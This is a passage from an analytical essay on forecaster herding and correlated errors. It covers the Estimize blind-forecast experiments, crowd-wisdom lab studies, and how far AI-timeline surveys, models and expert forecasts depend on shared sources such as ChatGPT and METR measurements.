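| Revision test, current consensus: herding | 74–79% | 62–74% | 89% |
| Revision test, lagged consensus: herding | 57–67% | 34–59% | 46% |
| Forecast-error regression: anti-herding | 58–66% | 30–58% | about 49% |
| S above one half (anti-herding side) | 82–85% | 71–80% | 77% |

Nearly nine in ten currency forecasters appear to herd when judged only by the revision test with the current consensus, but about three quarters appear to lean towards anti-herding when judged by S alone. The forecast-error regression indicated herding for only 1% or 2% of forecasters and gave no significant result for about half.

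The fall from 89% to 46% shows how much the result depends on what the researcher assumes forecasters knew, though it may also partly reflect weaker data. These polls ask for forecasts one, three, six and twelve months ahead, so the nearest earlier consensus for the same date is at least three months older and misses a lot of news. When Allayioti and Garratt averaged the slopes across forecasters, they got values between −0.83 and −0.91 with the lagged consensus, much the same as with the current one. The pull towards the centre was still there, but it was harder to establish for individual forecasters.

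Allayioti and Garratt interpret their evidence as a mixture of noise, differences of opinion and some anti-herding. They dismiss most of the herding result for the reasons Clements gives, but regard the tests based on outcomes as more robust. They also argue that currency strategists have good reason to stand out, because a distinctive forecast that proves right attracts clients.

That may be true, but noise biases the tests based on outcomes just as much as it biases the revision test. There is good reason to suspect noise here, because these forecasters seem to have had little useful private information. For forecasts one month ahead, at least 98% of them in every currency had larger errors than they would have had by assuming that the exchange rate would not change. If their disagreements contained little evidence, noise could explain most of the results in the table without any strategic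 behavior.

The paper also added measures of market volatility, policy uncertainty and geopolitical risk to the regressions, which hardly changed the results. This doesn't contradict Rülke and colleagues' finding about crises. Adding uncertainty as a separate term tests whether it explains the revisions or errors directly, whereas Rülke and colleagues claimed that forecasters herd more strongly when uncertainty is high.

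### When the consensus itself moves too slowly

Averaging many forecasts cancels most of the noise in them, so a test on the consensus avoids the main problem Clements identified. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, regressed the error of the consensus (outcome minus forecast) on its latest revision. If the consensus fully reflects the group's information, its revisions don't predict its errors. A positive slope means that the consensus moved in the right direction but not far enough.

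Suppose the consensus for HLMI moves from 2045 to 2040, and HLMI arrives in 2035. The revision was five years and the remaining error is another five in the same direction. If this happened regularly, the slope would be 1. At least three different groups could have produced it:

- Everyone has a private signal that deserves half the weight and gives it half. The signals average 2035, so the forecasts average 2040.
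- Conclusive evidence for 2035 is available, but only half the forecasters have read it. They say 2035 and the rest still say 2045.
- Everyone has a private signal that deserves three quarters of the weight, but they give it only half in order to stay near the old consensus.

Only the last group herds. In general, if forecasters give new evidence a weight of k, the slope is (1 − k)/k, so the test can measure k but not what k should have been. It can therefore show how sluggish a consensus is, but not whether forecasters copied each other. In the group that weighs private signals correctly, the average is sluggish only because averaging honest forecasts gives too much weight to the information they share, which here is the old consensus.

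One can run the same regression on each forecaster's own errors and revisions. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, did this for a range of economic and financial variables and found that forecasters typically over-react. When Allayioti and Garratt pooled the forecasters, they found over-reaction in all nine currencies at the six-month horizon. Reslow, however, found that individual forecasts of growth and inflation respond too little on average.

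Over-reaction would be evidence against herding, since people who stay close to the consensus should under-react to their own news. But noise affects the regression again when it uses individual forecasts. An error that makes the latest forecast two years too late adds two years to the revision and subtracts two years from the outcome minus the forecast. This makes the slope negative, so the forecaster appears to have over-reacted to news when she only made a mistake.

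For an event as distant as the arrival of HLMI, a researcher could use a later consensus in place of the outcome and test whether revisions tend to continue in the same direction. If AI timelines keep shortening from one survey to the next, the consensus might be adjusting too slowly to new information. But a few consecutive surveys can also move the same way because each followed new developments that pointed in that direction.

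## Experiments that hide other people's forecasts

The tests on economic forecasters couldn't rule out noise or slow updating, because nobody knew what a forecaster would have said without seeing the consensus. An experiment can provide that comparison by randomly choosing which AI researchers in a survey see the consensus. On average, the two groups will have the same evidence, make the same careless errors and be equally slow to update on news. If the forecast dates from the group that saw the consensus are closer to it, by more than chance would explain, then seeing it influenced their forecasts.

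Researchers are assigned at random to see other people's forecasts because, if they chose for themselves, they might look mostly when they had little evidence of their own and would have stayed near the consensus anyway. Even a perfect experiment of this kind can measure how far people move toward the consensus but can't show whether that is too far.

### Who looked at the page

Estimize is a website, founded in 2011, where anyone can forecast companies' earnings. Its page for each upcoming announcement shows past earnings, the Wall Street consensus and other users' forecasts. The site also records who opened that page before forecasting. Da and Huang used these records in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* to study 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings releases between March 2012 and March 2015. A third of the users were financial professionals, and many of the rest were students or worked in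 technology.

Users who had looked at the page for more than five seconds were about 0.7 cents a share more accurate than other users forecasting the same release. The difference fell to about 0.3 cents when Da and Huang also allowed for differences between users. But the average of all the forecasts was less accurate when more users had looked. The regression implies that its error would be 3.8 cents larger if everyone had looked than if nobody had, a large difference given that the median error was three cents.

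In 59% of releases, the average forecast of users who hadn't looked was more accurate than the average of those who had. Part of that advantage may come from the larger size of the group that hadn't looked, since only about 36% of the forecasts in a typical release came from users who had, and an average of more forecasts tends to be more accurate.

Da and Huang call it herding when people give any weight to others' forecasts. Under the narrower definition, herding means giving private information too little weight, but even the users in their study who had seen others' forecasts gave theirs about 18% too much, according to the same regression that Chen and Jiang used on stock analysts. Noise could produce that figure, and so could the site's points system, which rewarded bold forecasts that beat Wall Street.

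### How individuals improve while the average gets worse

Suppose a company is about to report earnings of $2.00 a share, and four forecasters have private estimates of $2.12, $1.92, $1.95 and $2.05. If they can't see each other's forecasts, they report those estimates. Now suppose they forecast in turn, and each forecaster after the first sees the average so far and reports the midpoint between that average and her own estimate.

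| | Blind | In turn, seeing the average so far |
|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | $2.12 | $2.12 |
| Second | $1.92 | $2.02 |
| Third | $1.95 | $2.01 |
| Fourth | $2.05 | $2.05 |
| Average size of an individual error | 7.5 cents | 5 cents |
| Average forecast | $2.01 | $2.05 |
| Error of the average forecast | 1 cent | 5 cents |

Nobody's forecast got worse and two improved greatly, but the error of the average rose from one cent to five. An identity that holds for any set of forecasts explains how:

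squared error of the average = average squared individual error − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own average. The squared error of the average forecast is 64.5 − 63.5 = 1 in the blind column and 43.5 − 18.5 = 25 in the other. Seeing the average reduced individual error by 21, but it reduced diversity, which had made the errors cancel, by 45.

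The first forecaster happened to be the least accurate, and her estimate received 55% of the weight in the final average. If she had been nearly right, the same behaviour would have helped. Over many releases, however, if the four private errors are independent and equally large on average, this procedure reduces individual squared errors by about 43% but increases the squared error of the average by about 48%.

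### Blind forecasts on Estimize

In 2015, Estimize let Da and Huang hide other people's forecasts from randomly chosen users on randomly chosen stocks. These users could still see past earnings and the Wall Street consensus. As soon as a user submitted a blind forecast, the site showed them the other forecasts and let them revise their own.

Forecasts get better as an announcement approaches, so Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with the one closest in time from a user who could see everything, and dropped pairs more than 24 hours apart. That left 103 releases with at least 15 pairs each. The two sets of forecasters had similar records, and about 27% of each were professionals. (The match isn't perfect, because users who got the blind page were more likely to submit a forecast at all.)

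Individual blind forecasts were about 0.2 cents less accurate on average, but the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate in 62 of the 103 releases. Da and Huang put the chance of such a result below 1 in 10,000 if the two averages were equally accurate. That seems far too low, because a fair coin tossed 103 times gives 62 or more heads about 2% of the time. The result is decent but not overwhelming evidence for blind forecasting.

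In a pilot covering the first 13 releases, many users revised their blind forecasts immediately, so the blind and revised averages could be compared for the same people. The blind average was more accurate for ten releases, less accurate for two and tied for one. Users who saw the other forecasts cut the weight on their private information by about half.

The margins in the pilot were tiny, though. For Apple, the blind average missed by 7.44 cents and the revised one by 7.45. The blind average's ten wins add up to 3.2 cents. Its two losses add up to the same amount, nearly all of it from the drug company Gilead. The blind average was better more often, but its mean error across the 13 stocks was the same as the revised one's.

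Because of the results, Estimize began in November 2015 to hide other users' forecasts from each user until that user had made their own. The Estimize average was more accurate than the Wall Street consensus 56.7% of the time before the experiments, and 64.1% of the time for the same stocks in the year after the change. The gain was over nine percentage points where ten or fewer people had forecast, and about four where more than thirty had. Other things about the site may have changed too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

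### Influence without accuracy

Da and Huang also asked whom the users followed. They ranked users by how often others viewed their forecasts, counting views from highly ranked users more. When the page included forecasts from many high-ranking users, users who viewed it gave even less weight to their private information. When high-ranking users forecast above the consensus early on, the final consensus tended to rise.

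A user's accuracy had no detectable effect on her rank, although the paper is inconsistent about this and later assumes that influential users are more accurate on average. Influential users could also mislead others. When they raised their forecasts on a day when the company's share price was falling, the final consensus became less accurate.

Some people in AI forecasting are also widely read, such as those Clarke's respondents named. The Estimize result suggests that a wide readership is poor evidence of accuracy, even on a site that publishes everyone's record every quarter.

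### Students guessing Swiss crime figures

Laboratory studies can more tightly control what people see. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. Each student answered each question five times and earned money for coming close. Between answers, the students saw nothing, the group's average, or everyone's answers.

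When students saw other people's answers, their own answers converged and they became more confident, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The correct answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. Compared with students who saw no other answers, a range around the middle answer had to include about one more person on each side to contain the correct one.

The study's title overstates this result. The group's central estimate didn't get worse, and Lorenz and colleagues note that it improved slightly. By the identity above, if diversity falls and the group's error stays the same, individual errors must have fallen. But the spread of answers became less informative, and it would have misled anyone who used it to judge how uncertain the group was, as people often do with AI surveys.

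Students' first answers, which they gave before seeing any feedback, also seemed closer together when they knew feedback would follow. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that students may have felt uneasy about publishing an answer far from everyone else's. If so, hiding other people's forecasts doesn't remove all their influence, much as Morris and Shin's model of rewards for agreement would predict.

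### An experiment where feedback helped

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola got a more favourable result with more people (Becker 2018, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*). They recruited 1,360 people online for tasks such as estimating the number of sweets in a jar. Each person answered alone and then revised twice. Some belonged to networks of 40 and saw the average answer of the people they were connected to, while a control group revised without seeing anyone else's answers.

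In networks where everyone had the same number of connections, the spread of answers fell by 43%, individual errors by 23%, and the error of the group's average by 10%. The error of the average didn't change significantly in the control group.

The average improved because people who started out more accurate revised less, which pulled the group towards their answers. They revised less even when Becker allowed for their usually being closer to their neighbours' average already. Becker also argues from simulations that the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues was too small to detect such an improvement.

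In other networks, one randomly chosen person was connected to far more people than anyone else, and feedback made no reliable difference overall. The error of the average fell by 43% when the central person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away.

### When does seeing others help?

The effect of seeing other people's answers depends partly on whether people first commit to their own. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (Frey and van de Rijt, 2020), people took turns choosing between two answers. When they could see how many had chosen each answer, individual votes became more accurate, but majorities were wrong more often. In earlier experiments where everyone voted alone and then revised, seeing the votes had helped. According to the European University Institute's *When the wisdom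 of the crowd turns negative*, groups in a second experiment eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but on hard ones a wrong early majority survived even after 100 people had answered.

Users in the Estimize pilot also answered alone before revising, so the pilot only partly fits this condition. But the consensus they then saw came partly from people who had already seen each other's forecasts, whereas the first round of feedback in the laboratory contained only independent answers.

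The effect of social influence also depends on how the first answers are distributed. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that unequal influence tended to help when the first answers had a long tail and to hurt when they didn't. A few extreme answers can dominate a simple average. Giving one person extra weight reduces the effect of those answers, because that person probably didn't give one of them.

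Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, suggest choosing between free discussion and an exchange of numerical estimates by looking at the share of people whose first answer lies on the same side of the average as the truth. If the most influential person is no more accurate than anyone else, that share is the chance that she pulls the group in the right direction. They argue that talkative or persuasive people gain far more influence in free discussion than in an exchange of numbers, so discussion should work better only when the share is above one half.

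The rule is hard to apply to AI timelines. Suppose five researchers forecast 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045 and 2100. Their mean is 2050, and four of the five forecasts are earlier than that. A discussion dominated by one random member has an 80% chance of moving the mean in the right direction if HLMI arrives before 2050, and a 20% chance if it arrives later. Nobody can tell which case applies until it is too late to choose the method.

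People also need a way to tell who knows more. In the simulations in *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions*, discussion worked better in the long run than averaging separate answers when members' skills varied, because members eventually learned whom to follow. Averaging worked better when their skills were similar. Sharing information can help professionals too. The University of Pennsylvania describes an experiment in which clinicians who shared information in structured networks improved more than clinicians who reflected alone. The worst clinicians in the networks improved significantly, and the best got no worse.

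AI researchers forecasting HLMI get no such feedback. A researcher who refuses to revise her forecast may know something others don't, or may just be stubborn. The Zurich students became more confident without becoming more accurate as a group.

### What happens when an analyst disappears

*Do Financial Analysts Herd?* (2023) uses mergers between brokerages as a natural experiment. When two brokerages that cover the same company merge, they often need only one of their two analysts, so the company loses a forecaster for reasons that have little to do with its earnings.

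The test relies on a game with a limited number of forecasters, which Kim and Shim analysed in 2019. As more people join the game, forecasts move closer together if forecasters gain by agreeing and spread further apart if they gain by standing out.

A small change to Morris and Shin's model shows why group size could matter. In this version, forecasters want to be near the group's average, which includes their own forecast. With two forecasters, each makes up half the average and pulls it toward her own forecast, so she has little reason to hide her view. In a large group, she barely moves the average, so she has to move her forecast toward the others' to be near it. In the earlier HLMI example, with equal weight on accuracy and agreement, the typical spread of the forecasts would be 4.4 years with two forecasters, 3.6 with ten and 3.3 with a very large number. Honest forecasts would have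 a spread of five years in a group of any size.

The mergers gave strong evidence of an incentive to herd, especially for companies that few analysts followed initially. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Bernhardt and colleagues that American analysts overshoot the consensus, although they also found less overshooting for companies that more analysts followed.

One weakness of the test is that a merger may change more than the number of analysts. Analysts learn from each other's published forecasts, so when one leaves, the rest have less information in common. Their forecasts could spread out even if nobody had a reason to agree or to stand out. The departing analyst may also differ from those who stay. The test does avoid the main problem with the S statistic, because steady noise widens the spread of forecasts equally before and after a merger and so wouldn't explain a change.

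### What would carry over to AI experts

Randomly hiding other people's forecasts would measure influence among AI researchers as well as it did on Estimize. There, forecasts by people who could see the others were about 11% less spread out than blind ones. A survey team could calculate this difference the day its survey closed for forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, without waiting for HLMI.

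It is much harder to find out whether hiding forecasts makes the average more accurate. Da and Huang could compare errors because companies announced their earnings soon afterwards, and even 103 announcements gave only moderately strong evidence. HLMI will arrive at most once, so forecasts of its arrival date can be checked against at most one outcome. Short-term AI questions can supply more outcomes, but people may defer more to others on questions about the distant future. Lorenz and colleagues presumed that herding is stronger where no correct answer exists yet, but they didn't test this.

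The benefit also depends on forecasters having private evidence. An Estimize user might work for the company or shop there, and hiding the consensus keeps her from setting aside what she knows to match it. If AI researchers have mostly read the same reports and differ because of rounding and guesswork, blind forecasts will mainly preserve noise and do little to improve the average.

A survey also cannot hide what respondents already know. Estimize still showed the Wall Street consensus on the blind page, so even its blind forecasters had a common number to start from. Similarly, a famous forecast can influence an AI researcher who read it before taking a survey, and an experiment that hides only the survey's own results won't detect that influence.

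## How dependent are the answers in AI expert surveys?

ESPAI comes close to collecting blind forecasts. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues gathered the names of about 21,800 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and emailed private links to the roughly 18,500 they could reach. About 15% responded. The invitations offered $50 and described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong views about the future of AI would be no more likely than others to accept. Respondents did not see anyone else's answers and knew the results would be anonymous.

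This design prevents copying within the survey, but respondents may already have read other forecasts, including the results of the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Recruiting people through their publications at least avoids drawing them from one social circle. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. Two of the groups had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised, and these supplied 115 of the 170 responses. All four groups gave median dates between 2040 and 2050 for a 50% chance of HLMI, which the survey defined less strictly than ESPAI does. But the conference groups put the average chance of an existential catastrophe at 18% and 24%, compared with 8% among highly cited AI authors and 6% among members of a Greek AI association. The attendees may have been worried before the conferences or become worried there.

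### What researchers predicted in 2023

| Combined forecast | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 |
| Probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction: median | 5% | 5% |
| The same: mean | 14% | 9% |

Full automation of labour means machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The last two rows are conditional on HLMI existing at some point.

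The 2023 ESPAI was still the most recent survey of its size when Sarma and colleagues wrote their review in early 2026. That November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a new survey in which more than half the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions are too different to establish a trend.

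### Wide disagreement and a lot of noise

The two timing questions concern nearly the same event. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job too. Yet the 2023 forecasts for them were 69 years apart. However, only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about jobs came after several about particular occupations. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap.

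Even the answers to the HLMI question depended heavily on how it was asked. A random half of the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and their answers put the 50% point 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 gives both versions equal weight, but nobody knows whether one version produces more accurate forecasts than the other.

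A wording effect is an error that respondents share, so asking more people doesn't remove it. If the best answer were halfway between the results from the two wordings, a survey that used only one wording would be off by eight and a half years.

The average answers to two questions about extinction are inconsistent. The 1,321 respondents who estimated the chance that AI advances will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, gave a mean of 16.2%. Another 661 estimated the chance that this will happen because humans can't control advanced AI, and gave a mean of 19.4%. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The difference is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The same inconsistency appeared in 2022.

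Some participants also made careless mistakes. Grace and colleagues report that 196 participants, or 7%, gave probabilities that fell over time, as if a milestone were less likely to have happened by 2043 than by 2033. Others entered a calendar year instead of a number of years. The researchers corrected or removed such answers, but they could catch only the obvious mistakes.

The answers also varied widely. On the first extinction question, the median was 5% and the standard deviation was 23 percentage points. One in ten participants gave at least a 25% chance to an extremely bad outcome of HLMI. If most respondents had repeated a figure they had heard, their answers would have clustered around it. Widespread copying therefore looks unlikely, though noise could still hide milder influence.

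Another reason to doubt widespread copying is that most respondents had given the subject little thought. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. The rest probably didn't know many of the dates other people had predicted. But they may also have had little private evidence, in which case they would have relied on general impressions of the field, which could easily come from the same headlines.

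### Why the forecasts moved together

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the combined date for HLMI moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved by 13 years between the 2022 survey, which closed in August, and the next survey, in October 2023. ChatGPT launched between the two surveys. Grace and colleagues added four venues for the 2023 survey, but respondents from the original two held similar views to the rest, so the change in the sample doesn't explain the shift.

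The shift has two plausible explanations. Thousands of researchers may each have seen progress speed up in their own work, in which case the shift summarizes a great deal of separate evidence, or they may all have watched the same few products appear.

Other answers in the survey support the second explanation. In 2022, 56% of ESPAI respondents said progress in their own area was faster in the second half of their time there than in the first, and in 2023, 60% did. This rise is small compared with a 13-year shift, though the question covers whole careers and could miss a sudden acceleration. Forecasts for specific tasks, such as folding laundry, also changed little. Of the forecasts for the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year.

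The expected waits for the distant milestones, by contrast, both fell by about 35%, from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 for full automation. This looks more like a general change of outlook than thousands of people separately reaching new conclusions. The change may still have been a sensible response to ChatGPT, but in that case ChatGPT is the main evidence behind it, and a reader who had already taken ChatGPT into account would learn little more from the survey.

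Respondents who took their first degree in Asia also expected HLMI 11 years earlier than those who studied elsewhere, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys found a similar difference between Asia and North America. Researchers within a region may read the same things or share an attitude to technology, and either would make their errors more alike than those of people from different regions.

### Who defers to whom

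Clarke's survey of forum users offers more direct evidence of dependence. Respondents most often said they deferred to themselves and Ajeya Cotra, followed by Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, all prominent writers on AI risk.

Counting names overstates the number of separate sources. Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano, Karnofsky and Cotra's timelines model into a single cluster because they all relied on similar assumptions or arguments. Clarke also suspected that some of the less popular names deferred to people in the main clusters, so someone who defers to one of these less popular names may be indirectly deferring to Cotra.

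The survey relied on volunteers and didn't measure how much weight they gave each source, so someone who relied almost entirely on Cotra looks the same in the results as someone who moved slightly towards her view. Respondents also had to decide how much study makes a view independent rather than deferential. They answered in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, so a list of influential names would probably look different now.

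Forum users who volunteer for a survey about timelines have usually read about the subject, whereas few of the conference authors who answered ESPAI had thought much about it. The forum users also deferred to ESPAI less than Clarke had expected. The two groups may have had little influence on each other, which would make deference a bigger problem among people who write about AI forecasts than among the conference authors.

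### A few models and one series of measurements

Specialists who never defer to anyone can still make the same mistake if they use the same model. Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model estimates how much computation the human brain performs and projects when AI developers will be able to afford a comparable amount. It gave a median date of around 2050. Tom Davidson's later model extends the approach to account for AI systems that speed up AI research. Other analysts have put newer data into these models and got dates around 2030.

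Sarma and colleagues describe this as a young field with few independent models and modellers, and note that nobody has systematically replicated the main results. Estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude. If the comparison with the brain is misguided, every forecast that uses it is affected.

The same person's forecasts can also appear under more than one method. Grace and colleagues compare their survey with model-based and judgment-based forecasts. The model-based group includes Cotra's biological anchors forecast, with a date of 2052, and the judgment-based group includes her 2022 update of her personal timelines, with a date of 2040. A reader who treated the two as separate evidence would count Cotra twice.

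More recently, many forecasters have relied on measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's "time horizon" for a model is how long a human professional takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, explains each change in its forecast dates, so the influence of the time horizon is easy to trace there.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The update listed four reasons, all involving time horizons: a new version of METR's series, results for new models, a faster estimated growth rate, and a lower estimate of the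 horizon an automated coder would need.

The forecasters knew this was a weakness. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two other inputs, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up those companies' software engineers.

METR then published a different kind of estimate, putting the pace of AI progress at Anthropic at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

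The forecasters responded to evidence they considered important and explained how, so none of this is herding. But if METR's estimate is badly wrong, all their forecasts are likely to be wrong in the same direction. Using more kinds of data helped less than it might have, since METR also produced the November estimate.

Expert panels see these measurements too. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, LEAP asked its panellists to forecast METR's time horizon in the same round as their dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). This put the same series in front of all of them, though it doesn't mean that they based one forecast on the other.

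### Do independent methods agree?

RAND's argument about agreement between methods is sound if the methods are independent. Suppose each method's forecast is three times as likely to shift towards earlier dates if AGI has become closer as if nothing has changed. Starting from even odds, three independent shifts would make it 96% likely that AGI is closer. If the same product launch caused all three shifts, the figure would be 75%, and a fourth shift caused by that launch would not raise it.

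Much of the evidence that Sarma and colleagues give for agreement overlaps. For the shift towards earlier dates, they cite ESPAI, Metaculus and Benjamin Todd's 2025 review of expert forecasts, which isn't itself a new forecast. They also cite an "independent European policy assessment" that reached a similar conclusion, but they say it reviewed the same evidence, and they list its publisher as RAND.

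They also treat investment in AI as an indirect forecast, since companies wouldn't spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on something they thought was far away. They are more careful with this evidence, pointing out that the biggest investors are often the companies that make the boldest predictions, and that companies may spend heavily just because they fear falling behind a rival.

The methods aren't completely dependent, though. ESPAI is probably the furthest removed from the others, because so few of its respondents had studied timelines. It also agrees least with them about the date. Sarma and colleagues give a Metaculus median of about 2033 in early 2026, 14 years before ESPAI's date, although the difference is partly due to Metaculus's easier definition and later forecast date. The models that Grace and colleagues list differ even more, with median dates from 2052 to later than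 3000. The dates from all the methods have moved earlier, as one would expect if they were all responding to the same advances.

Agreement between different kinds of forecaster has also proved a poor safeguard against error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The general public and the superforecasters are unlikely to have copied each other, so a shared surprise is a better explanation than herding. However, 18 months of unexpectedly fast progress is close to a single observation, even if it affected dozens of questions, so it can't be used to estimate how strongly these groups' errors are usually correlated.

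### Signatures and public changes of mind

A cascade is more likely in an open letter than in an anonymous survey, because people either sign or don't, and they do so in public and at different times. An ESPAI respondent who puts the risk of extinction at 2% and one who puts it at 40% could both reasonably sign the same call for caution.

Two widely publicised letters about the dangers of AI appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Over the same period, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean answer to the first extinction question barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%. If ordinary researchers had followed the famous signatories, their private estimates of the risk should have risen.

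This is a weak test, because other events in the same period could have made researchers less worried and hidden the letters' effect. Its result does fit the answers to a 2023 question about other people's fears of AI. Of the respondents who answered it, 55% thought misunderstandings of AI research explained those fears almost entirely or to a large extent. Researchers who think so are unlikely to change their minds because of a letter. But the survey can't show whether the signatories followed one another.

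Public changes of mind are similarly hard to count. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November 2026 that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. It appeared nine days after the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to 2027. Unless experts who announce earlier dates in the same month explain why they changed their minds, readers can't tell whether they had separate reasons or had all read METR's estimate.

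### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Forecasters who want to agree with each other, as in Morris and Shin's model, need only guess what the others will say. ESPAI includes a question about such guesses. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot".

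Given how widely the dates varied, 10% seems low. Many respondents probably thought their views were more typical than they were, and so would have had little reason to move their answers closer to their colleagues'. But people who had based their dates on what they thought was the general view could have given the same answers, so the question can't rule out herding.

Researchers can also be wrong about what their colleagues believe. The NLP Community Metasurvey, a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers by Julian Michael and colleagues, asked people to give their own opinions and predict how others would answer. Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that making systems larger would solve practical problems. Someone who adjusted her views to fit in would have moved towards a position less popular than she thought. Of the 327 participants, 36% agreed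 that AI decisions could plausibly cause a disaster this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that disagreement about risk partly reflects what people have read. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Those who worried least were also the least familiar with basic ideas from AI safety research. Similarly, ESPAI participants who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes.

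Arguments about AI risk may persuade people who study them, or people who are already worried may choose to read about the subject. Either way, experts who have read the same small literature don't provide independent evidence of danger. Experts who haven't read it don't provide much independent evidence of safety either, since they may all have overlooked the same arguments.

### Language models as a shared source

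Forecasters increasingly share another source, because they can all ask the same few language models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the formula for the effective number of experts, the three were worth about 1.2 independent models. All three tended to overestimate the probability of a yes.

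Some models' training data may have included the answers, so Spiro recalculated the correlation without the 27% of questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The result was 0.78.

This figure is easy to misread. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so any two forecasters share part of their error simply because they face the same outcome. Suppose two people independently pick random probabilities between 0 and 1, and half the questions resolve as yes. The outcomes add a variance of 0.25 to both people's errors, and each person's guesses add another 0.083 of their own. The correlation between their errors is

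0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75

That is almost as high as the correlation between the models, although the two people have nothing in common. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those figures come from other research and may not be comparable.

There is still some reason to think the models share avoidable mistakes. On the same questions, the Metaculus community had a mean squared error of 0.084, about half that of the models. If the community's error was entirely unavoidable, and the models had only that much error in common, the correlation between their errors would be about 0.5. The rest of the observed correlation would have to come from shared mistakes that a better forecaster could have avoided. One cause may be that Spiro gave the models only each question's title and background, while Metaculus users could follow the news.

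Spiro also looked for signs that language models had influenced human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The community's forecasts moved in the models' direction, with a correlation of 0.20, but they were also moving towards the correct answers. After Spiro allowed for that, the remaining effect was small and not statistically significant.

The test had only a 23% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones made after the start of February 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long and none of the three models had been released. It is therefore very weak evidence about forecasters in 2026, who have much better models and far more practice using them.

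A second test compared the kinds of question that humans and models got wrong. Before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns were very similar, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. Five areas are too few to conclude much, but the earlier similarity suggests that the models may have learned some of their biases from people. If so, a forecaster who checks her judgment against a model may find the same bias there and mistake it for confirmation.

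Sarma and colleagues used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to draft most of the text of their review of AI timelines, then checked and revised it themselves. They noticed no pattern of errors that pushed their analysis in one direction, but acknowledged that the models might share blind spots. Comparing the models' drafts would not have exposed a mistake that all the models made.

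## AI forecasting panels with repeated forecasts and known outcomes

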